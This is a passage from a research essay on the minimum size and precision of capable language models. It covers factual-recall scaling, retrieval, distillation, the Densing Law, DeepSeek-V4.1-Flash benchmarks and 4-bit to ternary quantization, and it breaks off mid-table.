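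Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). That agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, although these models' active parameter counts fall in a narrow range, which weakens any correlation with the score.

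To look for progress, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

**score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months since January 2024**

If factual recall followed the Densing Law, a claimed trend in which the parameters needed for a given ability halve every 3.5 months, β₂ would be about +0.0129 a month. The fitted value was +0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so there was no measurable improvement. But at the upper end of that interval, the size needed for a given score would have shrunk about 1.8-fold a year, compared with almost 11-fold under the Densing Law.

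Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a given model size, based on 30 models. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though Li had 10 models for that comparison. Several of the price trends discussed earlier rely on GPQA Diamond, so they are a poor guide to the future cost of tasks that depend on obscure facts.

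The study has serious weaknesses. Li produced the first version in about four days with AI agents and without outside review. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models and changed the scoring. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% band that extends roughly a factor of three in either direction.

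The trend over time is more reliable than the size estimates because it averages over many models. It held when Sturb and LawrenceC controlled for developer and model family, left out the reference models, and changed the scoring.

Refusals are harder to deal with, because Li counts "I don't know" as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older model. If open-weight models have also become more cautious, their scores may understate their progress.

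The selection of questions may also favour Li's conclusion. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. This removes many ambiguous questions, but also evidence against a close link between model size and knowledge. Leaving the reference models out of the regression doesn't fix this, because they still influenced which questions remained.

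Even if the trend is exactly flat, it reflects how developers have trained models so far and isn't a limit. They have had little commercial reason to make small models memorise obscure facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with filler text suggest that carefully selecting and repeating data could considerably raise the number of useful facts per parameter.

### How much knowledge does a task need?

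The floor matters only for tasks that need very many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have about 20 billion words, which they believe contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold that much at 2 bits per parameter. The estimate allows only about 0.7 bits per word and is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. But even if the true figure is ten times higher, 70 billion parameters would be enough, which is about a tenth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

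Li's tiers also suggest that common knowledge takes few parameters. The reference model for the second tier has 7.6 billion parameters, and the one for the third has 32 billion. The higher tiers contain facts that few jobs require, such as which field a researcher with a few dozen citations works in.

General training stores facts according to how often people write about them, which may have little to do with how useful they are in a particular job. Across 78 of Li's questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated strongly (0.77) with views of the relevant Wikipedia page. A model built for programming or laboratory work could keep the knowledge it uses at every step, leave out most of these other facts, and look them up when needed.

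### Replacing stored facts with search

Singh, Yu and colleagues (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026) tested how far retrieval can replace knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Retrieval means finding relevant text in an outside store and adding it to the model's input. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch and gave them text stores of different sizes. A store with only one token per parameter typically produced 91% of the largest gain they saw.

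Most of the gain remained when the store held only text from the model's training data. For the larger models, the gain from this text was 72 to 92% of the gain from new text. Retrieval was therefore mostly supplying information that the models had been trained on but had not retained, which is what a small model needs. However, accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved more for larger models. Small models gave the right answer a higher probability, but often not high enough to rank it above the alternatives.

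Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports much worse results for small models used as released. Given a passage that contained the answer, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong. It also failed on 42% of the questions it had previously got right.

Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey required an exact match, and accepting correct answers in other forms raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The models were older, compressed to 4 bits, and not specially trained to use retrieved text. Pandey also chose passages that contained the answer as a string of text, which doesn't guarantee that they support it. He found such passages for 756 of 1,000 questions in a sample of only 2% of Wikipedia, so some of the matches were probably accidental.

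Small models trained specifically to search do far better. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require several web searches, the 4-billion-parameter model in *LiteResearcher* (2026) scored 71.3% on the text questions, close to commercial systems. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports 69.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, level with many much larger models that also had search tools. These results show that size matters less when every model can search, but they don't directly compare a small model that searches with a large one that relies on memory.

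DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, needs about nine times as much arithmetic per token as a 4-billion-parameter model. If DeepSeek-V3 processes 500 tokens in all to answer a question from memory, the small model is cheaper as long as it processes fewer than about 4,600. Looking up five short passages adds perhaps 1,000 tokens, so the small model can do a simple lookup and still cost much less. These figures leave out attention and the cost of the search itself, but most of the extra tokens are input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens.

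Hard searches can reverse the result. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are difficult to find on the web, *LiteResearcher*'s model often had to visit more than 20 pages and ran out of its 128,000-token context. Processing that many tokens takes about 28 times the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's 500-token answer. A large model would also have to search for most of these facts, so it is fairer to compare how many searches each model would need.

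Larger models may need fewer searches. *SAGE* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost twice as many searches as OpenAI's GPT-5 on short questions but was less accurate. Stronger models seemed to break questions down better and choose better evidence. Some of that skill probably depends on stored knowledge, because a model has to know roughly what exists before it can look for it.

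Better search tools can supply part of what a small model lacks. In *AgentIR* (2026), an agent averaged 33 searches per question with ordinary keyword search, but 26 with a search engine that also used the agent's written reasoning. That search engine reached 66% accuracy, almost 18 points more than the model it was built on. *Seer* (2026) uses extra computation to predict which searches will be useful before running them. With this method, a Qwen model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token scored 79.6% on GAIA.

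Search helps less when the hard part is using the facts. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger systems on questions whose answers rely on cited papers, but that size still mattered for complex reasoning and unfamiliar fields. Singh and colleagues also expect that tasks requiring reasoning will still need parameters even with better retrieval. The minimum size of a model that can search therefore probably depends more on procedural ability than on how many facts it has to store.

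## How much of a large model's ability can a small model take over?

The counting bound gives a minimum size for a store of facts, but not for reasoning, planning or using tools, because nobody knows how many bits those abilities take. Evidence on how small a capable model can be therefore comes from training small models and testing them. The most direct method is distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher).

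### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns from the one token that actually comes next in a text. In the classic form of distillation, it learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", the text supplies only "Canberra", whereas a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%. The student then also learns which wrong answers are plausible. If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, the loss at each position is

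**loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)**

summed over every token *a* in the vocabulary. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

A simpler form of distillation needs only text that the teacher has written, such as answers or full reasoning traces. DeepSeek made small versions of its reasoning model R1 this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in ordinary training.

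A student that only studies its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. After one wrong step, it has to continue from text that the teacher would rarely have produced. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores every token of it. The usual loss swaps the roles of the two models:

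**loss = Σ q(a) × log(q(a) ÷ p(a))**

On-policy distillation penalizes the student, on its own attempts, for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it often gives a single score for a whole attempt, which is far less information. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the on-policy recipe of Alibaba's Qwen3 with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs. However, Jin, Min and colleagues show in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that this penalty makes the student's output less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain.

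### The floor set by size

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how good a student of a given size can get. They started from the usual pattern for ordinary training, in which the loss *L* falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

**L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ**

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. With unlimited data the *B* term falls to zero, so the lowest loss a model can reach depends only on its size.

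They then trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss *S*, with new values for the constants:

**S = T + T^(−c₀) × (1 + (T/(d₁U))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ**

*T* is the teacher's loss, and *U* is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same amount of data. Everything after the first plus sign measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the two factors that follow it, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

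A teacher that is too strong seems to help the student only slightly less. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one of the same size as the student improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, and one with 8 billion parameters improved it by 2.8%. The student's accuracy was about 40% before these gains, so the difference between the two teachers' effects is well under one percentage point.

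Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or compute, which grows with the student's size. If the budget must also cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives better results. Distillation can be the better choice for a developer that already has a teacher or wants to train several students from one. It therefore makes a good small model cheaper to train, but it doesn't lower the minimum cost of running a model of given capability.

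That floor comes from a trend fitted to one family of models on English web text. Loss on such text depends partly on obscure facts that few jobs need. The experiments also didn't include reasoning traces, which can have a much larger effect on particular skills. In Epoch AI's comparison, small models trained on R1's traces reached scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, that would otherwise have required orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the reduction in compute was only several-fold, and Epoch AI guesses that it would be similar across a broad range of abilities.

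### Training a small model for longer

Developers can also approach the floor without a teacher model, by training on more data. The rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. But a model is trained once and then run billions of times, so training a smaller model for much longer often lowers the total cost. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

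A small model can match a larger one that was trained on much less data. Among the teacher models that Lu and Liu trained, one with 0.7 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 12.5 after 300 billion tokens, slightly better than the 12.8 that an 8-billion-parameter model reached after 10 billion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training the small model took about 2.6 times as much compute, but it needs only about an eleventh of the arithmetic for each token it produces.

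But the large model in that comparison had barely begun training. After 30 billion tokens its perplexity was 10.0, which the small model never came close to. Tripling the data from 10 to 30 billion tokens cut perplexity by about 22% for both models. Going from 100 to 300 billion cut perplexity by 16% for the large model and 9% for the small one. Returns diminish sooner in a small model because the *N* term, which more data can't reduce, makes up more of its loss.

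### The Densing Law

The Densing Law combines all these improvements into one trend. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

**density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters**

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count, so a 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

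To find that size, they use a fitted S-shaped curve to convert the model's benchmark score into a loss on the correct answers. They then work out how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to reach that loss. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Among 29 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months.

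The fit shows that the best small models improved very quickly on these five benchmarks. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model four months after Mistral's release. The fit is weaker evidence about how far a large model can shrink, because Xiao and colleagues related size to loss using reference models of no more than 0.8 billion parameters and extrapolated the effective sizes of larger models. In their formula, a reference model trained on a trillion tokens can't get below a certain loss however large it is. As a well-trained model approaches that loss, its effective size goes to infinity, so density can double after only a small gain in score.

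Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test questions would also inflate the trend. They attribute much of the growth to more and better training data, so the law partly reflects longer training, which has diminishing returns. Compression contributed little. Of the pruned or distilled models they checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. They think developers hadn't trained the others for long enough.

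The trend toward smaller models of equal ability can't continue for long on tasks that need broad knowledge. If it did, a model with 10 million parameters would match one with 100 billion in under four years. At 16 bits each, 10 million parameters can hold at most 160 million bits, about a ninetieth of the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Li found that recall of obscure facts hasn't followed the trend at all.

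### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

A recent test of the trend comes from DeepSeek, which released its V4-Pro model in April 2026 and the smaller V4.1-Flash in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the new base model (the model before it learns to follow instructions and act as an agent) as comparable to V4-Pro's, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The Densing Law predicts a 2.7-fold reduction in parameters over five months, and the count fell 2.9-fold, from 1.6 trillion to 552 billion. However, the 552 billion excludes 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory called Engram, and including them makes the reduction 2.1-fold. The active parameters fell from 49 billion to 16 billion when writing and 8 billion when reading, which average to about a quarter of V4-Pro's.

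"Comparable" slightly overstates how well the smaller model did. V4-Pro's base model scored higher on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks, though its lead was less than three points on seven of them. The smaller model scored higher on MMLU-Pro and three tests of coding and school mathematics. It was furthest behind on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, where it scored 42.3% against V4-Pro's 55.2%. We would expect this pattern if procedural ability compresses better than facts do.

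After further training, V4.1-Flash overtook V4-Pro on nearly all the agent benchmarks. The last stage of that training was on-policy distillation from more than 40 teacher models, each the best available in some domain. DeepSeek attributes the gains to better training tasks and data, since the methods were standard.

A gap remains between V4.1-Flash and the best closed models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Successive versions of Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents work through a computer's command line, show it clearly:

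| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 43.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 34.4% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.6% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.9% | 11.8% | 12.4% |

V4.1-Flash far outscores V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which are both larger, so size alone can't explain these results. The results also don't show how much of V4.1-Flash's deficit against Claude Opus 5 comes from size, because Anthropic hasn't published Opus 5's parameter count.

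Tools seem able to replace some of the missing knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8% from memory and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3%. With tools, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9% and Opus 5 scored 63.6%. The questions are public, so searches may sometimes have turned up the answers, but the result fits the earlier evidence that search can substitute for stored facts.

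### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

The Terminal-Bench results also support the worry that distilled models look better on familiar tests than they are. All five models score within three points of each other on version 2.1 but are up to 39 points apart on version 4.0. The gap on version 2.1 is small partly because scores near 90% leave little room for differences, but anyone who compared the models only on that version would have concluded that V4-Pro could replace Claude Opus 5.

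*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. If small models also lag about four months further on private benchmarks, then at the Densing Law's rate, public benchmarks understate the size they need by a factor of about two. That is a modest correction to a trend of 11-fold a year, though the lag may be longer on real work. The analysis also compares open models with closed ones regardless of size, so it doesn't measure the lag of small models directly.

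There is also a theoretical reason to expect brittleness. *aiXamine* (2026) argues that students trained only on a teacher's text, as R1's were, become overconfident, so a small change in the input can completely change the answer. On-policy training, which V4.1-Flash had, should reduce this problem. DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash in eight agent set-ups with different instructions and tools, and its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%. The model also predicted text from DeepSeek's internal documents and code better than V4-Pro did. In Lu and Liu's experiments, distillation improved predictions more on unfamiliar kinds of text than on the kind the student had trained on.

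*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small models on tasks that can't have been in their training data. The tasks use eight invented tools and a made-up database, and get harder over six levels, from following an instruction to planning under several lasting constraints. Overall, a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters passed 60.0% of runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. The exception was long-term planning, where GPT-5 passed 10% of runs and Gemma none. Each pass cost about a third as much with Gemma, run on a rented H100, as with GPT-5 at OpenAI's list price.

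### Is there a minimum size for an agent?

Neither model was reliable on the planning tasks, and the best open-weight score on them, 16%, came from a model with 8 billion parameters. That model also beat the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family at every level. Within this range, how developers trained a model mattered more than its size. However, GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a stronger large model might have shown a wider gap.

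The clearest evidence that ability declines with size comes from the R1 students, whose scores Epoch AI lists:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
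| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. These students date from early 2025 and had no on-policy training, so the table doesn't show the most a small student can do. It also shows that distillation may save little arithmetic per token when the teacher is a mixture of experts, since the 32B student needs almost as much as R1 despite taking up about a twentieth of the memory.

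Long tasks also require high reliability at each step, because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and one error ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) measured *p* for 15 models on a simple order task. For three Qwen models with 1.7, 8 and 27 billion parameters, *p* was 0.980, 0.998 and 0.9995, which gives success rates of 36%, 90% and 98% over 50 steps. Even so, the smallest of the three used the least energy per successful 50-step task, at 2.4 kilojoules against 11 for the largest, because its failed attempts used little energy.

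If every error means starting again, that advantage disappears as tasks get longer, and the 27-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than the 8-billion one at roughly 1,000 steps. The success rates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be very different. If software can catch each error as it happens and repeat only that step, the smaller model stays cheaper at any length. The minimum useful size therefore depends on how easily someone can check the work. Tests can catch many errors in code, but a bad research plan may look fine for weeks.

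Other obstacles have less to do with the number of parameters. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that open-ended tasks and very long contexts remain hard for small agents, partly because deep searches exceed the context limits of its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models. V4.1-Flash handles a million tokens with 16 billion active parameters, so a model doesn't need many active parameters to handle long contexts.

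A very small model can be enough for a single narrow job. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes agents with fewer than 10 million parameters that solve specialised multi-step tasks involving language, sometimes more reliably than the models of up to 30 billion parameters that supplied their training examples. An agent for general work could hand its routine steps to such specialists. The chip maker's paper *Exstill* (2026) cites 2025 estimates by Belcak and colleagues that small models could take over 40 to 70% of the large-model calls in three agent systems, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost per call. If all calls initially cost the same, the total bill would fall only 1.6- to 3.1-fold, because the remaining calls would still need the large model.

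## How few bits per parameter are enough?

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run without removing any parameters, by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Sixteen bits was long the standard. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts both the memory a model takes up and the data a chip has to read on each pass to a quarter. Developers mainly quantize the weights, but they can also quantize the activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

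### How rounding works

The simplest method divides every weight *w* in a group by a shared scale factor *s* and stores the nearest whole number *q*. The chip later recovers an approximate weight as *q* × *s*. With 4 bits, a symmetric grid runs from −7 to 7, so

**s = largest |w| in the group ÷ 7, and q = round(w ÷ s)**

If the largest weight in a group is 0.14, the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.053 then becomes 3, which the chip reads back as 0.06. But if the group also contains one outlier of 1.4, the scale rises to 0.2 and every weight below 0.1, which can be most of the group, becomes zero.

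Large activations make this worse. *Bit-by-Bit* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in a layer's output is at most half the scale factor times the sum of the activations' absolute values. To reduce the error, the method duplicates the channels with the worst outliers and halves the weights in each copy. The layer's output stays the same, but the grid has a smaller range to cover.

The more common remedy is to divide the weights into small blocks, so that an outlier makes the grid coarser only for the other weights in its block. Each block needs its own scale factor, which takes up memory. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.25 bits per weight, so "4-bit" weights take 4.25 bits each.

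Two block formats, MXFP4 and NVIDIA's NVFP4, have hardware support on recent chips. Both store values as 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4), whose levels lie closer together near zero. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, for a total of 4.25 bits per value. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a more finely adjustable 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.5 bits. In tests on image-recognition models, *Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) found that rounding activations to FP4 without scales ruined the accuracy of most models, and that NVFP4's scales restored much of it in several of them.

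A learned grid fits the levels to a particular model instead of spacing them uniformly. A clustering method called k-means can place them where the model's weights are most common, which reduces the average error. The chip then looks up each stored code in a small table.

### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. It takes little compute and works well down to about 4 bits per weight. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, compared six such methods on Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For a fixed total number of bits, accuracy improved as precision fell from 16 bits per weight to 4, because the same memory could hold a larger model. The trend reversed at 3 and 2 bits, though at 3 bits larger models were damaged less.

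Ayadi and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty still separated right answers from wrong ones when the questions contained typos, slang or emojis. Mid-sized models at 4 bits did best on this measure, and several 4-bit versions of an 8-billion-parameter model did better than the original. Rounding to 4 bits doesn't seem to make a model less reliable on short questions.

Longer reasoning may be more sensitive to low precision. *QATFactory* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning at 16 bits. Simply rounding that model to the 4-bit NVFP4 format cut the average to 48.1%. A version trained with the rounding in place throughout reinforcement learning scored 50.8%, avoiding about two thirds of the loss.

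That second approach, quantization-aware training, computes the model's outputs with rounded weights but applies each update to a precise master copy. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the training software calculates each update as if rounding had done nothing. Over many steps, training produces weights that still work after rounding.

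Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that post-training rounding does more harm the longer a model has trained. They trained small models on up to 26 billion tokens, rounded the weights afterwards and fitted

**added loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/c)**

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters, *P* the number of bits after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since *a* and *b* are similar, the damage depends mostly on tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training packs more information into a model's weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. With enough data, further training makes the rounded model worse even though the 16-bit original keeps improving. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites a similar result from Ouyang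 and colleagues.

This is a problem for developers who train small models for much longer to make them cheaper to run, as Meta did with Llama 3. But Kumar and colleagues found that models trained at low precision lose less performance when their parameters are later rounded.

### What developers use in 2026

The leading open-weight models now store most of their weights at about 4 bits. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b keeps its expert weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking keeps its routed experts in a 4-bit integer format after quantization-aware training. Both leave the attention layers, the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and the output layer at higher precision. Experts suit 4-bit storage because they take up most of the memory and contain few outliers.

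DeepSeek stores V4's experts in FP4 and most other parameters in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The company added quantization-aware training only after pretraining (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 3.2 terabytes if all were stored at 16 bits, and 0.85 terabytes at 4.25 bits.

Activations are mostly still at 8 bits or more. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations, so it can't use the 4-bit arithmetic of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which is twice as fast as their 8-bit arithmetic. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) combines 4-bit rounding with a fixed pattern of zeros, and converts the activations to 4 bits as well. Its version of the DeepSeek model beat DeepSeek's own on two of four benchmarks. This suggests that 4-bit activations are feasible, but four benchmarks are too few to show that no capability is lost.

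### Trading bits for parameters

Fewer bits per weight leave room for more weights. To find the best trade, Kumar and colleagues proposed treating a model with imprecise weights as a smaller model with precise ones:

**N_eff = N × f(P), where f(P) = 1 − e^(−P/γ)**

*N_eff* is the effective number of parameters, which takes the place of *N* in the usual formula for loss. The constant *γ* measures how quickly extra bits stop helping. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, fitted the same formula to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters that they had trained with rounding in place. For learned grids they found *γ* = 3.32, which implies the following:

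| Bits per weight | Effective share of each parameter, f(P) | Effective capacity per bit of memory (16 bits = 1) | Parameters needed for equal capacity (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.25 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 4.25 | 0.72 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.25 | 0.49 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Going from 16 to 4.25 bits per weight multiplies the capacity per bit of memory by 2.7. Going on to 1.25 bits shrinks the weights another 3.4-fold but raises capacity per bit only 1.5-fold, because each weight then contributes much less capacity. Even if *P* could approach zero, the formula would allow at most 1.8 times the capacity per bit reached at 4.25 bits.

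The figure for 16 bits is an extrapolation, since the fit covers only 1.25 to 8.25 bits. This probably doesn't matter much, because even if 16-bit weights were no better than 8.25-bit ones, the first gain would be 3.0 instead of 2.7.

Kumar and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from nearly the same formula. They estimated that 7 to 8 bits is the best precision for training, and that going below 4 would require models more than four times as large. Maskey and colleagues point out that the earlier work lacked block scales and learned grids. A larger reason for the difference is that Kumar's estimate assumes activations and attention are rounded as well as weights, so the factor *f(P)* appears three times. Capacity per bit then depends on *f(P)*³ ÷ *P*, which peaks at about 1.9 × *γ*. With the *γ* of 3.71 that Maskey and colleagues found for uniform grids, the peak is at about 7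 bits. The two papers therefore largely agree about weights, and very low precision looks attractive only if the activations stay precise.

### Three models in the same memory

Maskey and colleagues then trained three models that each take up about 7.8 gigabytes: one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits, and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. They trained all three on the same 150 billion tokens, followed by a short period of instruction training.

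| Benchmark | 4B, 16-bit | 12B, 4-bit | 31B, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 9.9% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| HumanEval Instruct (coding) | 26.2% | 36.0% | 42.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2% | 63.5% | 62.7% |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on all 12 benchmarks. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine, usually by a little, with its clearest leads in coding. We would expect the difference between these two to be small. The embeddings and output layers stay at 16 bits, and if they count in full, the formula gives 3.9 billion effective parameters for the 16-bit model, 8.6 billion for the 4-bit model and 10.7 billion for the 1-bit model.

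The comparison favours large models in that every model was trained on the same data, so the 31-billion-parameter model used about eight times as much training compute as the smallest. It was also trained on only five tokens per parameter, far fewer than a commercial model would be. A model trained on so little data for its size may not need precise weights. Kumar's results on post-training rounding suggest that precision matters more as the amount of training data per parameter grows.

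### Ternary models and stored facts

Ternary models, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, have also scored well on benchmarks. Storing one of three equally likely values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. In *Spectra*, Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) trained a ternary model with 3.9 billion parameters that matched a 16-bit model with the same number of parameters on their benchmarks, while taking up less memory than a 16-bit model with 830 million. It was still worse than the larger 16-bit model at predicting web text.

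In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured how much models remember when trained at several precisions. They repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, in which models had stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Each model had slightly more to learn than it could hold. With the usual training schedule, ternary models stored 36% as much as 16-bit ones at the smallest size, 9% at a nominal 25 million parameters and 6% at 50 million.

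This was hard to see from the loss of the 25-million-parameter models, where an 11-fold gap in stored facts came with a perplexity only 1.6 times as high. It was easier to see at 50 million parameters, the size the 6% figure comes from, where perplexity was 2.9 times as high.

The ternary models had learned more facts earlier in training and then appeared to lose them. The cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The usual schedule lowers it gradually, and the models spent a long time at rates between about 0.0001 and 0.0002. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar held healthy 25-million-parameter models at rates in this range, all eight runs collapsed.

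The damage was confined to the month of birth, which the ternary models never learned to predict. Because this error persisted, training kept enlarging the output weights for the 12 months until the models gave high probability to wrong months. Making the month predictable from the person's first name prevented the collapse.

Keeping the learning rate high for 90% of training and then lowering it quickly partly cures the collapse. This raised the ternary models' capacity 2.7-fold at 25 million parameters and 4.3-fold at 50 million. With this schedule, they stored about a quarter as much as 16-bit models at each of the three sizes tested. Lowering only the output layer's learning rate also prevented the collapse in models trained from scratch.

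A quarter is a better estimate of the loss from ternary weights than 6%. The scoring formula subtracts a penalty for confident errors about the month from the credit for everything else the model knows, even though a collapsed model's other predictions were essentially unchanged. If no attribute can score below zero, the 6% becomes 11%. Even then, errors about the month can cancel the credit for knowing the day and year, because all three belong to one attribute.

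Dividing the stored facts by the bits that hold them shows which precision uses memory best. These figures are for the 25-million-parameter models:

| Weight format | Bits of facts per parameter, usual schedule | Bits of facts per parameter, quick final drop | Bits of facts per stored bit, usual schedule | Bits of facts per stored bit, quick final drop |
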